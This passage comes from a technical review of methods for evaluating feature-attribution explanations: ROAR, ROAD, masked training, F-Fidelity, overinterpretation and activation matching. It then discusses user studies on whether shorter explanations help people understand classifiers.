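2. The highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% are replaced with the average colour.
3. A new network trains from scratch on the altered training images.
4. The faster the new network's test accuracy falls as more pixels disappear, the better the ranking.

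On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, Hooker and colleagues removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

They then tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Simple gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

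ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose the original recognises aeroplanes by their wings, and the explanation correctly marks the wings. Once the wings are removed, a new network could learn to rely on the sky and remain accurate, so ROAR would give a correct explanation a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant features can hide a good ranking.

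They also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, which is closer to the definition of a sufficient set, but this test barely distinguished the methods. If a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy, a better selection has little room to stand out.

Smooth rankings also seem to score better on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM scored slightly better than its own method. The difference disappeared when it smoothed its own maps. Smoothing probably helps because a pixel is then removed together with its neighbours, from which its value could otherwise be inferred.

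### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR removes it. But the hole is on the same side as the object was, so the new network can still answer correctly.

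They separate this effect with mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the image after the removal and filling of the marked pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the class information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask itself. The third is the class information that the mask adds once the altered image is known.

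In the left-or-right example, suppose both classes are equally common and the background is plain. The mask then gives 1 bit, which determines the class, and the remaining pixels add 0. If the filling is a recognisable grey, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The new network can then be perfectly accurate, so a perfect explanation gets the worst possible score. If the filling makes the hole invisible, the third term is 1 and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which is the correct result for a perfect explanation.

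Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The mask shapes therefore carried most of the class information that a ROAR test would measure.

An alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have weight 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, ROAD solves for their values together. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no errors when the fill was a fixed colour, but many more when ROAD filled them.

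The new filling also made the tests agree more closely. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first should rank explanation methods similarly. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. With the new filling, retraining changed the rankings little (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 with the results without retraining), so ROAD skips it and takes about 1% of the time that retraining needs.

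Two tests that agree may both be wrong, since they could share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A method that selects solid regions for a compact explanation may therefore score better than one that selects scattered pixels, even if both are equally faithful.

### Training the classifier on masked inputs

Another reply is to train the classifier on masked inputs before explaining it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, first question the usual form of the objection. They argue that, for a particular trained network, the probability certainly fell because the features were replaced, and that a network trained on masked inputs would be a different network.

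Their own objection is that the network never learned what to do with masked inputs, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A removal method explains a prediction by replacing the only word with a mask token and comparing the two outputs. No training example showed the classifier what to predict for that token, yet every explanation depends on this prediction. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but these explanations partly reflect chance.

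Hase and colleagues therefore add a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label as the original. Each copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made the classifiers much more robust to missing words and lowered their accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

They also compared search methods at fixed explanation sizes, giving each method the same amount of computation. Only one method, a local search that runs from several starting points in parallel, consistently beat trying random sets. It improved sufficiency by up to 5.4 points and comprehensiveness by up to 17 points over the next best method. LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients did not consistently beat random search, so a well-known method may not be worth its computing time if the goal is only a good score on these tests.

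Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the training to every degree of masking. They leave half of each batch complete and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. They then use a statistical test to check for signs that the masked test inputs are unfamiliar to the model. They note that such a test can detect a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

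One test of an explanation method masks the most important words, recomputes the importance of the remaining words, and repeats. The method counts as faithful only if this hurts the model's performance more than masking random words does. Recomputing matters when evidence is redundant. In the toy input, no single feature is necessary at first, but once feature 1 is gone, removing feature 2 changes the predicted class.

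In a comparison of nine importance measures on models for 16 datasets, those that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. Because the faithfulness score now takes little compute, it is also possible to search for the explanation that maximises it. But a high score is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because the explanation was chosen for that score.

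Masked training has an advantage over ROAR and EVAL-X because it lets us test the model that people will use. EVAL-X instead trains a separate predictor on random masks. But masked training can't help with a classifier already in use, since further training would change it.

### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on inputs with up to a share β of their features removed at random. As in EVAL-X, random masks keep the copy from learning a code. The test then removes random features from the explanation, but never more than a share β of all the features in the input. If an image has 1,000 features and β is 10%, the test removes at most 100, even from an explanation that contains 400.

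Zheng and colleagues checked whether such tests work by using explanations whose correct ranking they already knew. They took an explanation from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise. A sound test should rank these versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well four deletion tests recovered this order, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes random parts of the explanation but does not fine-tune the classifier.

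| Images and original explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Leakage may be the reason, because the shape of a clean Grad-CAM region can reveal the class, and noise destroys that shape. F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row, although 0.60 is far from perfect.

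When Zheng and colleagues kept the important features instead of removing them, all four tests recovered the correct order on both image collections. On boiler sensor data, however, plain fidelity scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, R-Fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore distort tests of sufficiency too, but how much depends on the data.

This experiment is easier than most real comparisons, in which two methods select different features and nobody knows which selection is better. It also assumes that the original explanation was good. Like ROAR, F-Fidelity tests a modified network, though fine-tuning probably changes the network less than training from scratch.

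Zheng and colleagues also propose using the test to find the right size for an explanation. They prove that if features fall into groups of equal influence and the explanation ranks them correctly, the expected deletion score rises until the explanation contains all of the most influential group, and falls beyond a certain larger size. The peak would then suggest how many features to include, though the features of a real image may not form such clear groups.

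### Overinterpretation

The dispute over unfamiliar inputs matters most when a tiny set of pixels keeps the prediction but looks meaningless. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found many such sets. They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier treats parts of an image as strong evidence for a class but people see no evidence there.

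On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels (about 50 of 1,024) were enough on average for 99% confidence when the rest were replaced by the average value. On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for complete images.

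The ImageNet sets often lay near the borders of the photographs and outside the main object. For example, the set for a pizza covered the edge of the plate and the table, the set for a giant panda included bamboo, and the set for a traffic light included sky.

These locations depend partly on the search. To handle large images, Carter and colleagues used gradients to remove many pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, this faster search also found sets near the edges, while the original search produced a different pattern. One cluster along the bottom border came only from how the original search broke ties. Each set is still sufficient, but the concentration at the borders is weaker evidence about what the classifier normally uses.

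Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.17 |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 94.76 |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.08 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27 |

On ImageNet, networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, versus about 77% for the ordinary network on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which hold for new images from the same dataset.

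Leakage weakens this conclusion. The search chose pixels that supported the class the first network predicted from the full image, even for test images. A new network could therefore learn to predict the class from the positions of the selected pixels, whatever their values. Random selections control for the number of pixels but not for the information in their positions. Networks of other designs also learned well from the selected pixels, but they could have used the same information. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues later did for other explanations, would show how much the positions reveal about the class.

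### A poor explanation or a strange classifier?

These sets may be poor explanations. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and the search looks for a choice that one particular network responds to strongly. The network need not process those pixels the way it processes a whole photograph. The sets also worked badly for other networks trained on full images. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random training run, classified 25.8% of the first one's sets correctly. On average, the original networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full images, which suggests that the search had found unusually favourable inputs.

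The other reading is that the explanations are accurate and the classifier uses patterns that people don't see. The selected pixels keep their original values, unlike the pixels in adversarial examples. The same kind of search can also recover known patterns. In earlier work, Carter and colleagues used it to explain networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Across 422 datasets, the sufficient sets were closer to the known binding patterns than other methods' explanations were.

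If the second reading is right, a method that favours smooth regions or recognisable objects would hide the problem. Carter and colleagues warn that such methods could lead users to think a model behaves as intended when it doesn't. Sufficient sets were also smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images.

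The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, and both may be partly true. A set of pixels that keeps the prediction on a mostly blank image shows how the network responds to those pixels in that setting, but not that the network depends on them when the rest of the image is present. Removing the set from the full image would help test this. If the prediction stays the same, those pixels were at most one of several sources of evidence for it.

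When Carter and colleagues dropped a random 20% of pixels in training and testing, the sufficient sets grew. ResNet18's accuracy fell by about one point on ordinary images but rose from 75.08% to 80.35% on corrupted ones. The researchers suggest that dropping pixels disrupts misleading patterns. It also trains the network on images with missing pixels, so some of the earlier sets may have been small only because the network responded oddly to blank areas. Combining several networks also enlarged the sets, as one would expect if each relied on different patterns.

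### Matching internal activations

If a masked image can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, one remedy is to require similar computations inside the network as well. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, develop this idea from *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*. They train a small mask-producing network for each image, which takes seconds, while the classifier stays fixed. Part of the objective is

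Σ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e))

where x is the full image, e is the masked image, φ_ℓ gives the activations in layer ℓ, d measures the difference between them, and α_ℓ sets the weight of the layer. Other terms preserve the predicted class and all the class probabilities, and keep the mask small, connected and close to binary. A final term requires the class to survive when random noise fills the removed area.

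In principle, matching activations can distinguish explanations that produce the same output. Suppose a network implements the toy rule with two internal units, one for feature 1 and one that is active when features 2 and 3 are both present. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both units are active. Keeping only feature 1 switches off the second unit, and keeping only features 2 and 3 switches off the first, but the class stays the same in both cases. Only a set that contains features 1, 2 and 3 keeps both units active.

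The more complete explanation is also longer. If each feature adds λ to the objective and each changed unit adds a, {1} has a total of λ + a and {1, 2, 3} has a total of 3λ. The longer explanation has the lower total only if a is greater than 2λ. If λ is greater than a/2, the search returns {1} again, which leaves out the alternative evidence.

Suhail and colleagues' results show the same conflict. With only the activation and output terms, the mask kept nearly the entire image. Compact masks appeared only with a strong size penalty, whose weight ranged from 5.3 to 80 among their ImageNet examples. The size of an explanation therefore depends heavily on settings chosen for each image.

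The compact masks did not reproduce the original output closely either. For a photograph of a dog, a mask that kept about 5% of the pixels raised the class probability from 0.26 to 0.53, and for a photograph of apples, a mask raised it from 0.10 to 0.62. Suhail and colleagues attribute such increases to removing irrelevant background. But if removing pixels changes the probability this much, those pixels are relevant to the output, even if they count against the predicted class. An explanation of the original low confidence would have to include them.

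Some masks suggest that the classifier may rely on shortcuts. One included a dog's leash as well as the dog, and another covered the decorative print on a toilet seat that the classifier had labelled "paint brush". However, Suhail and colleagues did not remove the leash or the print from the full images to test whether the prediction changed.

The EXP-CAM paper also describes its masks for handwritten digits, which keep 1% to 2% of the pixels, as more faithful than the larger sets from a logic-based method. Their smaller size alone doesn't show that they are more faithful, because the logic-based sets have to preserve the class under every allowed change to the other pixels, while EXP-CAM trains its masks only against random noise.

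The paper shows example images but reports no faithfulness scores, and it includes no experiment that removes only the activation term. It is therefore unclear whether matching activations makes these masks more faithful or whether the other terms would have produced similar masks on their own. A direct test would find masks of equal size with and without the activation term, then compare them under a removal rule that neither search used.

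## Do people understand shorter explanations better?

Faithfulness tests measure a classifier's outputs, so they cannot show whether a reader learns anything from a short explanation. The usual argument for short explanations is that attention and memory are limited. Five words take less time to read than a page, and the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) add in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that one item can be a familiar chunk. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A reader may likewise take in a whole phrase or image region as one item, so a limit of about seven items is not necessarily a limit of seven words or pixels.

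User studies measure at least three outcomes: whether people can guess the model's output from the explanation, whether they notice the model's errors, and which explanation they prefer. A short explanation can do well on one outcome and badly on another.

### Guessing the output from part of a review

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, studied the first outcome with LimitedInk, a rationale model that lets the user choose how much of a text to select. To select k words, LimitedInk uses the same concrete relaxation as L2X and adds the penalty

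λ₁ Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ ‖sort(m) − m̂‖

where sort(m) puts the mask values in order and m̂ is a sorted mask with exactly k ones. The first term is the fused penalty, and the second works like the area penalty in extremal perturbations. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, the 50% model had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that read everything.

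They then took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. For each review they prepared a rationale of each length and, as a control, randomly chosen phrases of the same total length. Participants saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. Strings of dots of random length replaced the hidden words so that participants couldn't infer the review's length. No participant saw the same review twice. In total, 110 crowdworkers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

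With 10% of the text, people guessed the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for random text. The table gives their F1 scores at the other lengths.

| Text shown | Negative reviews: LimitedInk | Negative reviews: random | Positive reviews: LimitedInk | Positive reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
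| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The shortest rationales were evidently no better than random text, but it is less clear that they were worse. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference, but their test compares the labels people chose, not how often those labels were correct. If every answer was coded as 1 or 2, the standard deviations could not exceed 0.5, yet the reported values are 0.71 and 0.54.

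Shen and colleagues suggest the gains level off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier work on these reviews selected 10% to 30%. The exact point is uncertain, because they tested nothing longer than 50% and the score for positive reviews was still rising.

The study covers one dataset and one explanation method. A bigger problem is that it includes only reviews the model classified correctly. People can often judge a review's sentiment after reading half of it, and for these reviews a correct judgement always matches the model's. Some of the improvement with longer explanations therefore comes from understanding the review better, not the model. The random-text control removes part of this effect, and LimitedInk's lead over random text still grew from 0.03 at 20% to 0.10 at 40%. Including misclassified reviews would make the test stronger, because on those reviews a reader could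 match the model only by predicting its mistake.

### Explanation as a message

Treviso and Martins, who treat an explanation as a message to a layperson, found that far fewer words can be enough. Their measure is the communication success rate:

(1/N) Σₙ [L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ))) = C(xₙ)]

C is the classifier, E is the explainer, which selects words from text xₙ, and L is the listener, who guesses the class from those words. The bracket is 1 if the guess matches the classifier's decision and 0 otherwise.

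In one experiment, two human listeners saw the selected words from 200 film reviews as a shuffled cloud. An explainer trained jointly with a machine listener sent 2.7 words on average, and the people recovered the classifier's decision 96.75% of the time. The contrast with LimitedInk's shortest rationales probably arises because training rewarded this explainer for choosing words that a listener could interpret, while LimitedInk's selector only had to choose words that worked for its own predictor. However, an explainer can also succeed by sending any word that plainly means "positive", even if the classifier hardly used it.

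The same approach failed on the sentence pairs of SNLI. Listeners saw the whole second sentence and a few words from the first. With an average of 2.8 words from the jointly trained explainer, the machine listener recovered 93.5% of the classifier's decisions, but people recovered only 58%. The explainer and the machine listener had apparently learned a code that people could not read, despite the safeguards against this. The choice of words mattered more than their number. Words that people had highlighted were just as few, but readers found the correct label from them 83.25% of the time, compared with 70% for the explainer's words.

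Treviso and Martins also tested messages of different lengths for the same classifier. Some contained a fixed number of the words with the highest attention weights, and others contained every word with a non-zero weight. They used sparsemax and a similar formula called 1.5-entmax. The table gives human success rates in per cent, with the average message length in brackets.

| Attention formula | Film reviews, short | Film reviews, long | SNLI, short | SNLI, long |
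|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 89.00 (5 words) | 87.75 (12.8) | 68.25 (4 words) | 72.25 (8.0) |
| 1.5-entmax | 89.25 (5 words) | 86.50 (27.2) | 70.00 (4 words) | 75.25 (12.9) |

The differences are small for a sample of 200 texts, but the best length seems to depend on the task. A few strong adjectives can reveal the sentiment of a review, while the relation between two sentences may depend on several words together.

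As messages grew longer, a machine listener matched the classifier's prediction more often at first, then less often. Treviso and Martins expected this, because a listener that receives the whole text classifies it independently, without using any information about the classifier. They take this as a reason to prefer shorter explanations. But their listener was a simple model that ignores word order and makes more mistakes than the classifier, so human readers may not show the same decline.

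People can guess a model's decision correctly without understanding the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

### Longer rules and more features

Controlled experiments can vary length more precisely by using invented rules. Lage and colleagues gave people rules about the food or medicine that suited an alien, so prior knowledge would not help. The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants used them to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right after a change to the input. Excluding people who failed the practice questions left 59 participants in the food experiment on length and 69 in the medical one.

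Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took roughly 8 to 9 seconds longer than two. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant in only one of the two experiments, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. People also rated longer rules as harder to use. Accuracy did not change significantly, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy ahead of speed.

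Each new concept slowed people down by about 6 seconds, more than an extra line did. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time instead of defining a name for it. Replacing a long description with a technical term can therefore make an explanation harder to use.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

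In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices confirmed both findings.

This is good evidence that a small model is easier to simulate, but weaker evidence about short explanations of large networks. Participants could calculate the model's output for any apartment because the two weights and a constant were the entire model. A sufficient set shows which features are enough to keep a network's prediction, but not how the network calculates the prediction from them.

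*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) found no benefit from showing fewer features on a different task. The study showed 796 people the top 1 to 19 features of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. The estimated effect of the number of features was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. But the explanations hardly helped at any length, so length could make little difference. People chose correctly 54.8% of the time with random importance values and between 50.9% and 61.6% with real ones.

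### Noticing errors

People were no better at catching the mistakes of the model that was easiest to simulate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which both models predicted far too high a price. Showing participants the weights, whether there were two or eight, made them correct this error less than showing them only the prediction.

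Too much information may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment that added a note pointing out unusual apartments. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better when they had estimated every price before seeing the model. Prompting people to look at the input first may therefore help them detect errors more than shortening the explanation would.

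Some evidence suggests that long explanations encourage people to rely on a model too much. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical software by Adrian Bussone and colleagues. In that study, very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short ones avoided over-reliance but reduced trust.

Recent results on explanations written by language models are mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people follow AI predictions more often, largely when the predictions were wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people recover from errors in logic problems but did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. Neither result comes from comparing shorter explanations with longer ones.

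### What people prefer

People often prefer shorter explanations, but not the shortest possible. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of a meeting schedule that gave two, three or four reasons. They moderately preferred two reasons to three (effect size 0.28) and much more strongly preferred two to four (0.56 to 0.62). In an earlier study cited in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts per explanation, and accuracy was highest with at most 8.

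Very short explanations can be less persuasive. Maehigashi and Yamada's *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* found that people in a route-planning task accepted AI advice more often with explanations of 300 or 1,000 Japanese characters than with 50. Acceptance did not differ significantly between 100 and 300 characters. However, acceptance is a doubtful measure of quality because people can accept bad advice too.

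*CoAX* (2026) varied the number of attributes in an explanation, but used simulated participants. As the number grew, the participants' understanding fell when they had no explanation and rose when they saw how much each attribute contributed. Real readers might tire or lose track, so this result still needs to be tested with people.

Few studies appear to compare grouped and scattered features directly. In the closest evidence, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that people's judgement of a highlighted word's importance depended on how the words beside it were highlighted and on whether the words formed a phrase. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes highlighted words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, and notes that phrase pairs found by an earlier method resembled those people had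 marked. It is therefore plausible that grouping helps readers, but this resemblance does not measure how well they understand an explanation.

Some readers would rather know why the highlighted words matter than see more or fewer of them. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, disliked word highlighting. One asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance.

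### Length and simplicity

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) call length at best an imperfect guide to simplicity. In their theory, a good explanation helps the listener make better decisions. The speaker weighs this benefit against the effort of producing and understanding the message, which depends on its obscurity and complexity as well as its length.

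In one of their examples, Bob asks his flatmate Alice why his milk is gone. Charlie, Dana or both took it, and Bob wants to confront whoever did. Suppose both took it, but Bob considers the three possibilities equally likely. If Alice names only Charlie and Bob takes her answer literally, he has equal reason to confront Charlie alone or both of them. If he gets a reward of 1 for confronting both and 0 for confronting only one, his average reward is 0.5. If Alice names both, he gets 1. The longer answer is therefore better unless the penalty for its extra length is at least 0.5.

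Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose Bob wonders whether Charlie is cross only because Bob was late or also because he forgot Charlie's birthday. If Alice says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday was not a cause, since she would have mentioned it. A reader may make the same inference from a smallest sufficient set, and it can easily be wrong. For example, the loan applicant whose explanation names only income may wrongly conclude that age and postcode had no effect.

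### Adding context without misreporting the model

A reader may need words that the classifier did not need. Shen and colleagues describe a selector that picks out "life affirming" but misses the "not" before it. Highlighting all three words would suggest that the classifier had taken the negation into account. Highlighting only "life affirming" and printing "not" in grey lets the reader understand the review and suspect that the classifier made a mistake.

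The theory of Harding and colleagues supports this distinction. Saying that a prediction happened "because of" a feature means claiming that the feature was a cause, but showing the feature as background does not. A report can therefore include context and still be accurate if it displays the context separately from the explanation. LimitedInk's longer rationales do not need this separation because its predictor receives all the selected words.

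Adding words to the highlighted set itself is riskier, because the larger set is no longer minimal and, with a fixed baseline, may not even be sufficient. Anyone who enlarges a set should at least run the classifier on the new one.

Readers may still confuse context with evidence. The experiments on neighbouring words suggest that the words around a highlight affect how people interpret it, and participants in the fake-review study took explanations to be partly about the review and partly about the AI's reasoning. A written warning can help, but *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that listing everything an explanation omits is impractical and could overwhelm people. To test a display, researchers could show readers the same highlights with and without grey context and ask which words the classifier had used.
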